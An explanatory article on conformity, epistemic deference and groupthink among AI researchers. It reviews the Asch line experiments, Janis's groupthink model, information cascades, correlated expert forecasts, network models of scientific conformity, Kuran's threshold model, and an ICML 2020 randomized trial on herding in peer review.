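# Conformity and epistemic deference within AI research communities

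## What conformity, deference and groupthink mean

Conformity means moving one's stated or actual view towards a group's because the group holds it. Epistemic deference means adopting someone's view because they seem better placed to know, without fully checking their reasons. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when a close-knit group under pressure suppresses its doubts and decides badly. These matter for AI because a fairly small set of researchers, many of them colleagues, judge how capable and how dangerous the technology will become. Outsiders tend to read agreement among these researchers as a sign that they are right, but how good a sign it is depends on how they came to agree.

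Suppose a researcher joins a frontier AI company, one of the few that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. When she arrives, she thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Her AI timeline, or forecast of when AI will reach some advanced level of capability, is several decades. A year later, she gives roughly the same answers as the company's leaders on both points. An observer who knows only this cannot tell why her answers changed, or whether her beliefs changed too.

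### Five explanations for one change of view

She may agree with the company's leaders because she has seen the same evidence, which would not be conformity. Inside the company she reads unpublished test results and works with models that the public will not get for months, and anyone with the same evidence might reach the same conclusion.

Or she may have deferred. That is reasonable, since nobody can check every argument and a person who has worked on a question for ten years usually knows more. But deference makes it easy to count the same opinion more than once. Her independent impression is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, while her all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others think. Suppose her independent impression is a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chief executive says 25%, and she splits the difference at 15%. A colleague who has already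 heard the chief executive and treats her 15% as a fresh judgement counts the chief executive's opinion twice.

Social pressure is a third possibility. If colleagues treat doubters as naive or disloyal, she may voice fewer doubts than she has. Money could have a similar effect even if nobody disapproves of doubt. Her salary, her shares and her next job may all depend on the company doing well, and some views of AI risk are easier to reconcile with the company's success than others.

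The last explanation is selection, in which a group comes to agree because of who joins, stays or leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Selection cannot fully explain her case if she really did change her mind. It may still explain most of her team's agreement if interviewers favoured candidates who already shared the leaders' outlook and the people who disagreed have since resigned.

| Explanation | How the agreement arises | An observation that would set it apart |
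|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | She has seen the same results as the leaders | Outsiders who see those results, without knowing the leaders' view, come to the same view |
| Deference | She trusts the leaders to know better | When the leaders change their view and give no new reasons, hers follows, even in anonymous answers |
| Social pressure | Disagreement costs her approval | Her anonymous answers differ from what she says in front of colleagues |
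| Pay and career incentives | She gains if the company prospers | After she leaves, her view shifts if she has sold her shares, and shifts less if she has kept them |
| Selection | The company hires and keeps people who already agree | New hires agree on their first day, and the staff's average view moves when hiring changes though no individual's does |

These tests are less clear-cut in practice than in a table. Someone who leaves a company loses her colleagues, her salary and her access to internal evidence all at once. Fear of losing one's job produces the same gap between anonymous and public answers as fear of a colleague's disapproval. And someone with money at stake may come to sincerely believe the convenient view, in which case there will be no gap for an anonymous survey to detect.

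### Saying and believing

Most later work on conformity uses a distinction that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They defined informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". In practice, normative influence means following others to gain approval or avoid a penalty. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person can repeat what the group believes while disbelieving it, or take an opponent's opinion as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

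Deference is therefore a case of informational influence, and social pressure a case of normative influence. The open textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* treats a change of private opinion as the normal result of informational influence. Psychologists call public agreement without private acceptance compliance, and public agreement with private acceptance internalisation. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, has a wiki entry on the subject. *Conformity Bias* (Vladimir_Nesov, Grognor and PeerInfinity, 2012) describes a tendency to behave like the rest of a group "even if doing so goes against your own judgment". This definition fits compliance well, but it is a poorer fit for internalisation, where the researcher's own judgement has changed. Internalisation is also harder to detect.

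### The line experiments

The best-known evidence on conformity comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how he gathered seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them a line on one card and three lines on another. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three was as long as the first. All but one were secretly working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard nearly all the others answer before he did.

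People judging such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of the critical rounds. That figure is a share of answers, though popular accounts sometimes misreport it as a third of people. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, some yielded nearly every time, and individuals were consistent throughout.

Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. Some who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right, which is informational influence. Others said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results, or took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some who held out had also come to believe that the majority was correct, but they still reported what they saw because they thought it was their duty. So people with the same belief gave opposite answers.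 All the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had done it.

The size of the majority mattered only up to a point. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but no more often against fifteen than against three. Unanimity mattered much more. When Asch gave the subject a single partner who answered truthfully, errors fell by three quarters. In another version, the lone dissenter chose a line even worse than the majority's, and subjects' errors still dropped to 9%. If the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the subject yielded about as often as people who had never had a partner, but some of the partner's effect remained if he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean.

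Comparing public with private answers helps show how much of this conformity was only in what people said aloud. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had 14 subjects write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud. The error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the rate when subjects answered publicly. Deutsch and Gerard put subjects behind partitions, where they pressed buttons and watched lights that appeared to show the others' choices. Across two series of rounds, the average subject made 7.08 conforming errors face to face and 5.92 in the booths, about a sixth fewer. Neither arrangement was fully private. Nearly all of Asch's writers assumed that he would compare their sheets with the majority's answers, and many of the students in the booths did not realise that nobody could identify them. Each condition had only 13 or 14 people, so the exact sizes of these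 differences are not very reliable. Some conformity remained in both experiments, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed what remained in theirs to people taking the others' answers as evidence.

Two further results from the booths are relevant to companies. Deutsch and Gerard told some subjects that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. This reward for collective accuracy made individuals less accurate. Their errors more than doubled, to an average of 12.47, and seven of the fifteen subjects spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others. Company shares are also a collective reward, but the parallel is loose because they reward the firm's success rather than anyone's judgement. In the second result, subjects made fewer errors when they first wrote down their own answer. They averaged 1.37 errors if they wrote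 it on an unsigned sheet, and 3.90 if they wrote it on a pad that they then wiped clean.

Asch's results have held up fairly well. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 studies of the line task from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries with more collectivist values. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 students, five confederates per group and six critical rounds out of ten. Subjects followed the wrong majority 33% of the time. A second group earned one Swiss franc for each right answer, on top of a flat 20 francs for taking part, and its error rate was 25%. These small payments for right answers reduced conformity but left most of it in place.

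Earlier experiments found that paying people for correct answers can either reduce or increase conformity. According to Franzen and Mader's summary of an experiment by Baron and colleagues, the chance of earning $20 cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people the most popular answers to trivia questions and found that money for correct answers made them follow the crowd more. Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on such findings. The two may be compatible, since anyone can see the lines in Franzen and Mader's experiment, whereas people who don't know an answer but badly want to get it right have good reason to copy. Questions about future AI are much more like the hard tasks. Deutsch and Gerard add a qualification, which they had no data to test, that if I can see a question is as difficult for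 others as it is for me, I have no reason to trust any one of their guesses above mine.

Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five political questions after the confederates had answered. Of the subjects, 72% said they wanted more power for trade unions when the confederates were for it, compared with 29% when the confederates were against it. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This is a large effect, but the subjects gave their opinions aloud, were not asked again in private and, as Franzen and Mader note, may rarely have thought about the questions before.

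Unlike colleagues, the subjects and confederates in Bern were also strangers to each other. The limited evidence suggests that closeness increases conformity. Bond and Smith cite a Japanese study in which students conformed much more to a majority of friends than to one of strangers. A Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* found more conformity when the majority came from the subject's own group.

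### Janis's model of groupthink

Unlike Asch, Janis studied groups that had to make decisions together. In the early 1970s he compared American policy failures, including the lack of readiness at Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, with two decisions he thought were good, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

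In *Groupthink*, Aldag (2022) describes the resulting model as a causal chain. The first condition is a cohesive group, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. The second is faults in the group's structure: insulation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial, no habit of working methodically, and members of similar background and ideology. The third is a stressful situation, in which the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, and recent failures have shaken its members' confidence.

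Out of these conditions, Janis argued, grows a striving for agreement with eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- rationalising away of warnings
- belief in the group's inherent morality
- stereotyped views of opponents
- pressure on dissenters
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- self-appointed "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information

He then expected the group to discuss only a few options, ignore new information about the risks of its first choice, never reconsider the options it rejected, make little use of experts and draw up no plan in case things went wrong.

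Janis confined the term "groupthink" to "hot" decisions, those made under great stress, and diagnosed it only when practically all of the symptoms were present, along with the conditions and the failures. Most people who use the word today, including about AI companies, apply a much looser standard.

### How groupthink fared in tests

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and the eleven laboratory experiments then available, and found little support for cohesion, which Janis thought the most important condition for groupthink. Experimenters had made groups cohesive by assembling friends, telling members that their personalities matched, or offering a prize to the best group. They found weak effects, no effects, or the opposite of what the theory predicts. In three of the experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. A meta-analysis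 of nine studies by Mullen and colleagues found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, with some sign that it did harm in large groups whose cohesion rested on personal liking. Defenders of the theory reply that a label and a false personality score hardly create a real group. This is a fair objection to the experiments, but the historical cases also give cohesion little support. Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions with an ideal description of groupthink, and found that faults of structure and procedure strongly predicted the striving for agreement, while cohesion and stress predicted it only weakly.

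Janis's claim about directive leadership held up better. Of the five laboratory studies that examined the leader's role, four supported him and the fifth gave mixed results. In one, by Flowers, groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher, and each member held some facts that the others lacked. Groups whose leader had been trained to push a view brought out fewer of those facts and proposed fewer solutions. Leana asked groups to recommend the order in which a firm should lay off six employees. When a directive leader stated a preference early, the group tended to adopt it, but its members agreed with it less in private. An outsider could not have detected this compliance from the group's recommendation alone.

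McCauley reexamined Janis's material and judged that in two of six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers had complied without being persuaded, while in the other four they had come to believe in the policy. He found that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promotes a preferred option, and similarity among members. Similarity depends partly on how members are selected.

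Janis's groupthink model as a whole has little support. Aldag, a management scholar and long-standing critic of the theory, reports a role-playing experiment by Park in 2000 that tested 23 of the links the model predicts. Two came out as Janis had expected, and seven were statistically significant in the *opposite* direction. Aldag concludes that the theory has lasted because of good storytelling and hindsight. Two years before Park's experiment, Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory, and argued that a case can count as groupthink without showing every symptom. But if any handful of symptoms is enough, almost any decision qualifies once it is known to have gone badly.

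Decent evidence supports a narrower claim, that a group tends to hear fewer facts and weigh fewer alternatives when its leader argues for an option early. Close friendships among an AI laboratory's staff are therefore weak evidence of groupthink. It would be stronger evidence if the chief executive announced a preference before the discussion started.

### Disagreement that nobody sees

The illusion of unanimity on Janis's list is related to an older and better-defined concept, pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members believe. Aldag traces the idea to Richard Schanck, who described in the 1930s how each person who dislikes the group's preferred course thinks he is alone and so keeps quiet. This silence is enough to mislead the group, even if nobody lies.

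Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one does not hold because of expected social or material consequences. A researcher might do it because she fears her colleagues' disapproval or because she fears for her shares. When many people do it, others get a false picture of what the group thinks. Herding, which means doing what others do instead of acting on one's own information, can create an equally false picture without any fear. In an information cascade, for example, each person rationally copies those who went before, and private evidence stops reaching the group.

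Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that 40% of a company's researchers privately doubt its safety plans. If an anonymous poll finds this and only the executives see the result, each doubter may still think she is the only one. If the executives show the result at a staff meeting, each doubter learns it and knows that everyone else there has too. Asch's truthful partner did something similar on a small scale by giving his answer aloud in front of the whole row. In the economist Timur Kuran's threshold model, each person speaks out once enough others have, so the outcome depends on how many people are willing to go first.

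## What formal models predict when researchers follow one another

Unlike Asch's subjects, who sat in one room and answered within minutes, members of a research field watch one another for years, and many never meet. Economists and philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how opinions spread through such groups. In some of these models, the group settles on the wrong answer fairly often even though everyone is honest and reasons well.

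### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 people who choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first, and she goes to A. The second person can infer her tip. It cancels his own, so he relies on the 51% chance and goes to A too. He would have done so whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

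Nobody in this example reasons badly. Banerjee attributed the outcome to what he called a herd externality. The second person loses nothing by ignoring his own tip, but everyone after him loses the information his choice could have given them.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented the same idea that year, in a version that makes it easy to calculate how often a group goes wrong. Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to take up a new method, which is as likely to work as not. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. Each sees what the earlier researchers chose, but not why, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

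Say the method does work. The first researcher follows her evidence, so she takes up the method with probability 0.7. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with her choice, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel and he tosses a coin. That gives three possible outcomes for the first two people:

- Both take up the method: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
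- Both reject it: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- They choose differently: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

If the first two researchers both take up the method, the third can infer that it has about a 75% chance of working. If her own evidence is against it, the chance falls to 57%, still better than even. She therefore takes it up whatever her evidence, and so does everyone after her. A wrong cascade begins in the same way when the first two both reject a method that works. If they choose differently, their choices cancel and the third researcher starts afresh. After ten researchers, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. The share of sequences that end in the wrong cascade is 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

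If 101 researchers decided without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. The majority of even three such researchers would be right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the late members of a queue, however long it is. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people who see only others' choices get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing everyone's evidence. In this example they get about 18% of it.

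A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. If the first researcher is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second defers to her when they disagree instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him defers too, so the whole queue is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if every researcher were right 70% of the time. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which Bikhchandani and colleagues read as a way to avoid this problem. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing each other's choices. Both arrangements fit the laboratory evidence on groupthink, in which leaders did most harm when they stated a preference early.

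Cascades are also easy to break. In the example, everyone in the queue is only 75% sure, even if a thousand people have already joined. One public result against the method, no more reliable than a single researcher's private evidence, lowers that to 57%. The next researcher with unfavourable evidence of her own is then only 36% sure and rejects the method. A better-informed latecomer can also break the cascade, as can someone who trusts her own evidence more than she should. Even a suspicion that the facts have changed may be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues worked out a case in which the right choice has a 5% chance of changing and the crowd's behaviour has a more than 9% chance of flipping. AI researchers get new models to test every few months, so a pure cascade about what AI can do should not last long.

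The model fits research less well where people publish their evidence, because later researchers can read the earlier data, and contrary evidence accumulates and eventually changes their minds. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply that even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory and must accept many of one another's conclusions without checking them. They therefore expect a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. This seems right for most of what a researcher believes, but less so for her beliefs about her own speciality.

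Cascades also depend on choices being coarse, such as yes or no. If the third researcher reported how sure she was, she would say 57% or 88% depending on her private evidence, and everyone could tell which way that evidence pointed. A forecast given as a probability or a year therefore preserves information that a yes or no would hide. But many decisions in a research career are yes or no, such as whether to accept a paper, join a company or move to a topic that everyone else seems to be working on.

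### How many opinions a consensus contains

The hundredth researcher to choose knows that most of those before her were copying, so she is no more confident that the method works than the third researcher was. An outsider who mistook the 99 earlier choices for independent judgements would be almost certain that it works.

The case for trusting large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the votes are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of 3 is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of 11 about 92%. When each voter is right only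 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Researchers asking about technology that does not exist yet cannot be sure whether they are right more than half the time.

Independence is the condition that research communities most obviously break. Its importance is easiest to see with numerical forecasts. Suppose that n researchers each forecast the year of some event. Each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The sum of the errors has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², because there are n individual variances and n(n − 1) pairings that each add ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average forecast, σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives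 the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

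The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, no matter how many experts there are. Averaging removes the part of each error that is specific to one person but leaves the part that everyone shares. If a typical expert is wrong by ten years, the average of 100 independent experts is typically wrong by one year. With a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about five and a half years, and asking another 900 experts hardly helps.

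The correlation in this formula, ρ, is between people's errors, not their opinions. A hundred chemists agree on the boiling point of water because they are all right. Nobody can measure the errors in forecasts of an event that has not happened, so any value of ρ for forecasts of advanced AI is a guess, perhaps guided by how similar the same people's errors were on earlier questions. Errors can also be correlated without deference, since researchers who never discuss the question may make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbooks or looked at the same benchmark.

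Deference can also make a group more accurate while lowering the effective number of opinions. Suppose one forecaster is typically wrong by four years and 99 colleagues copy her. Their 100 forecasts amount to one opinion, but that opinion is more accurate than the average of the 100 correlated experts above. So the researcher in the earlier example may well have improved her estimate when she moved it halfway towards the chief executive's.

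### Networks of scientists

In the cascade model, people receive evidence regardless of what the group decides. Scientists mostly have to produce their evidence, and a field that gives up on an idea usually stops testing it.

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, adapted a model from economics to study how scientists influence one another. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, one of which succeeds slightly more often, but nobody knows which. She uses the one she currently thinks is better and shares her results with the colleagues she is linked to. Everyone updates their beliefs correctly. In a common version of the model, a scientist's belief about a method works like a tally of successes and failures. Suppose her belief about a new method is equivalent to two successes in four tries. If she then sees two successes in ten more, she expects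 it to work 4 times in 14, or 29% of the time, and goes back to the old one. Those ten trials may have been unlucky, but if all her colleagues see them, they may drop the new method too, and then nobody will collect the evidence that would show it is better.

Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it reaches agreement more slowly. Philosophers of science call this the Zollman effect. When researchers have fewer links to one another, fewer of them see any one unlucky run of results, and some go on testing.

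The benefit of fewer links holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the model's parameters and found that the benefit often disappeared. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) reports that it remained for "hard" problems, where the better option is difficult to identify. When options are hard to tell apart because they are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm. Rosenstock and colleagues call cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. In a later overview, Zollman (2025) writes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe. Although the mechanism behind the effect is real, the effect is therefore a weak argument for keeping AI companies from seeing one another's results.

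Scientists in these models care only about which method works. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave them a wish to fit in as well. A scientist's payoff from a method is

k × (colleagues using it − colleagues using the other) + the success rate she expects from it,

where k is the strength of the wish to conform. Take k = 0.1, with success rates of 50% and 55%. If three of her colleagues use the worse method and two use the better one, switching from the majority's side to the minority's costs her 0.2 in conformity. The better method gains her only 0.05, so she will stay with the worse one even after she has learned the true rates.

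Weatherall and O'Connor ran thousands of simulations with ten scientists in randomly drawn networks. Without conformity, the group reached a correct consensus 96% of the time. With conformity set at k = 0.1, everyone ended up using the better method in only 55% of runs and the worse one in 44%. All ten used the same method in 99% of runs, but in only about 16% did they all believe it was the better one. In the other runs where they all used the same method, at least one scientist used it without believing in it. Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician, was in that position when he hesitated to perform a smallpox inoculation in front of his English colleagues, despite having overseen a successful one in Turkey.

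Conformity did more damage when there were more methods to choose from. At k = 0.5, groups found the best of five methods 19% of the time, about the same as picking at random, compared with more than 88% without conformity. Conformity did less damage when one method was much better than the other. The shape of the network also mattered. At k = 0.1, scientists arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, settled on the better method in 87% of runs. Adding one central person linked to everybody cut that to 57%. In networks made of two tight groups joined by a single link, the groups settled on different methods in a quarter to half of the runs if conformity was strong enough. The person who links the two groups may learn which method is better and still not use it, so her group never sees it tried.

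Weatherall and O'Connor describe an earlier model of Zollman's in which conformity often helps. People in the model can state opinions but cannot share evidence, and adopting the majority view pools their independent information, as Condorcet's theorem describes. Conformity loses most of that benefit when scientists can read one another's data. Groups with accurate private beliefs are less likely to stay stuck on a bad method if scientists sometimes act on their own beliefs regardless of their colleagues.

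### When listeners allow for conformity

*Truth and Conformity on Networks* (Mohseni and Williams, 2019) models people who sensibly give less weight to agreement when the speaker risks nothing by agreeing. In each round, one person receives private evidence and publicly states which of two claims she believes, and the others infer what they can from her statement. Speakers differ in how much they value accuracy and how much they value agreeing with their neighbours, and listeners do not know how much any particular speaker values each.

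A speaker who gives 60% of the weight to accuracy and the rest to agreeing with her neighbours will endorse a claim she thinks only 17% likely to be true if they all support it. If they all reject it, she will endorse it only when she is more than 83% sure. If they are evenly split, she says what she thinks. A listener therefore learns very little when she agrees with her neighbours, but her dissent is strong evidence that she is confident and cares about accuracy.

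Mohseni and Williams found that dissent from unanimous neighbours was the most informative kind of statement, but it was rare. On average, people revealed most when their neighbours were evenly divided. In simulations with up to 20 people, the ring did best and the star, where everyone is linked only to one central person, always did worst. When a ring is near consensus, a single dissenter ensures that each of her two neighbours hears both opinions. This frees them both to speak honestly, much as one truthful partner freed Asch's subjects. A company in which staff mainly look to the chief executive is closer to the star.

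The two models of conformity predict different long-run outcomes. Mohseni and Williams prove that their community eventually believes and declares the truth, whatever its network. Weatherall and O'Connor find that some groups stay wrong permanently. The main difference is that someone who conforms in Weatherall and O'Connor's model also stops testing the alternative. People in Mohseni and Williams's model keep receiving evidence even while they repeat what their neighbours say, and enough of them care about accuracy for some of that evidence to reach others. Conformity in an AI company should therefore do more lasting harm if it affects which experiments people run than if it only affects what they say in meetings.

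None of these simulations estimates how often a real field goes wrong. The percentages depend on invented values of k and on fixed networks, and Weatherall and O'Connor warn that many of their detailed results change with the settings. They do consider it a robust finding that conformity generally makes a community less successful.

### Preference falsification and tipping points

Kuran devised his threshold model to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including their participants. Open dissent risks punishment or disapproval, and the risk falls as more people dissent. Staying silent is also unpleasant, because people dislike professing what they do not believe. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before she will.

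In a hypothetical team of ten researchers, nine privately doubt their company's safety plan, and the tenth supports it and will never speak against it. Each doubter has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak out before they will. The nine thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks out unprompted, and the one with a threshold of 1 joins her. The other seven doubters are each waiting for at least three people to speak, so dissent stops at two.

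Now suppose that the threshold of one of the two researchers at 3 falls to 2, perhaps after she gets a job offer elsewhere. She speaks, which makes three dissenters. That is enough for the other researcher with a threshold of 3, whose dissent is enough for the person with a threshold of 4, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken. This happens because one person became slightly more willing to speak, and nobody has changed their mind about the plan.

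An outsider who saw two critics before the change and nine after it might wrongly conclude that opinion had swung against the plan. The outsider could just as easily mistake silence for agreement, because selection can silence many more people than it removes. If the researcher with a threshold of 0 had resigned before anyone spoke, nobody else would have started, and the team would have looked unanimous despite having eight silent doubters. If the person with a threshold of 4 had left instead, dissent would have stopped at four people even after her colleague's change.

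The way dissenters organise also affects how many of them speak out. In the original team, where dissent stopped at two, all nine doubters would sign a letter that becomes public only once nine people have signed it, because each would then be joined by eight others and no doubter's threshold is higher than eight. The 2026 staff letter may be a real case of tipping.

The model is hard to test because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, and people may not know their own. Afterward, it is easy to find a set of thresholds that fits whatever happened. The model also simplifies by considering only how many people have spoken, when a doubter may care more about whether one respected colleague has spoken than whether five strangers have. Anonymous surveys can still test the model, because if it is right, they should show substantial disagreement before any public break.

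### Predictions for a research field

Each model applies under different conditions, and the same field may meet several of them at once.

| Model | Condition | Prediction | What would change the field's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Researchers see colleagues' choices but not their evidence | A few early choices decide what everyone does | One good public result, or someone better informed |
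| Correlated opinions | Researchers share sources, training or mentors | Asking more of them barely improves the average | People whose evidence or methods differ |
| Conformity in a network | Researchers prefer to work as their colleagues do | Practice is uniform, private belief is divided and rejected ideas go untested | Someone who tests the unpopular idea anyway |
| Kuran's thresholds | Public dissent is costly | Dissent stays rare and then spreads suddenly | A few visible dissenters, or a safe way to speak together |

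The most useful difference between these explanations is how they predict researchers will react to a strong public result against the prevailing view. In a cascade, researchers' public and private views should both change quickly. If researchers are hiding their doubts, their anonymous answers should change first, and their public statements may hardly change until somebody prominent speaks. If shared training has given them all the same blind spot, many may explain the result away in private as well.

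A field can also move from an information cascade to a consensus enforced by penalties. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that most real cases mix information with penalties for deviating, and that only the penalties make a consensus harder to break as more people join. A cascade based on information alone is no harder to break with a thousand followers than with ten. Researchers might adopt a view because two or three respected people held it, and only later come to treat doubters as naive or disloyal. By then, a result that would once have changed everyone's mind might not be enough.

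## The herding experiment in peer review at ICML 2020

In an information cascade, the first few people to choose can determine what everyone after them does. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi et al., 2020) tested whether the first person to speak has a similar influence when machine-learning researchers discuss a paper. The trial took place during the real peer review for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field.

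### How a conference chooses papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which count for about as much as journals do in other sciences. At ICML 2020, three or four reviewers usually read each paper separately and scored it from 1 to 6. The authors then had 12 days to reply. After that, the reviewers read one another's reviews and discussed the paper on a private online forum, where they could change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, joined the discussion and then helped the programme chairs make the final decision.

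Small changes in scores can affect many decisions, because papers are often close to the cut-off. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models decisions at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which accepted 29% of papers in 2026. In this model, about 30% of the decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a score by one level.

Area chairs choose how to start a discussion. Some call on the most enthusiastic reviewer, some call on the most critical, and others speak first themselves. If the first speaker sways the rest, whether a paper is accepted depends partly on its area chair's habits. Researchers cannot tell from ordinary records whether this happens, because a reviewer who volunteers to go first may be unusually energetic and might have dominated the discussion anyway.

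### Two orders of invitation

Stelmakh and colleagues looked for borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. Each paper needed an average initial score between 2.7 and 4.5, with at least one score of 4 or more and at least one of 3 or less. No reviewer could be the highest scorer on more than one chosen paper, or the lowest scorer on more than one. This gave them 1,544 papers, which they divided at random.

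For 755 papers, the experimenters asked the reviewer who had given the highest score to open the discussion and later asked the reviewer who had given the lowest score to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They gave the chosen openers access to the forum two days before telling the other reviewers that discussion had begun.

The second invitation was meant to keep the same kinds of reviewers in both sets of discussions. Many reviewers never join the discussion. At NeurIPS 2016, another leading machine-learning conference, reviewers posted a message about only 30% of the papers assigned to them. If the researchers had invited only the highest scorers in one group and only the lowest scorers in the other, they would have added enthusiasts to one set of discussions and critics to the other. Acceptance rates might then have differed even if the order of speaking had no effect.

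The researchers did not tell reviewers or area chairs about the experiment, so an invited opener looked like a volunteer to everyone else. This improved on an earlier experiment by Weisband, in which randomly chosen openers had much less influence than people who volunteered. Everyone in Weisband's groups knew that the opener had been chosen at random, so they may not have seen that person as a leader.

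### The result

| | Highest scorer invited to open | Lowest scorer invited to open |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions that the highest scorer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions that the lowest scorer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average initial score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |
| Average change in the opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Average change in all reviewers' scores | +0.01 | +0.01 |
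| Change in the spread of scores (standard deviation) | −0.23 | −0.21 |

The invitations clearly changed who spoke first but did not noticeably change who took part. The highest scorer joined 79% of discussions in both groups, and the lowest scorer joined 87% in one group and 84% in the other.

If reviewers followed the opener, papers should have been accepted more often when the highest scorer was invited to open. Their acceptance rate was 4 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher). The p-value was .122, meaning that if the order made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence of herding.

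Not every invited reviewer went first, so these figures understate any effect of changing the opener. The invitations changed the opener from the lowest scorer to the highest in roughly 44% of papers. If they affected decisions only by changing the opener, dividing the figures by 0.44 gives a rough estimate of a 9-point fall for those papers, with an interval from an 18-point fall to a 2-point rise. Even after this correction, the data suggest that the predicted effect is small or absent.

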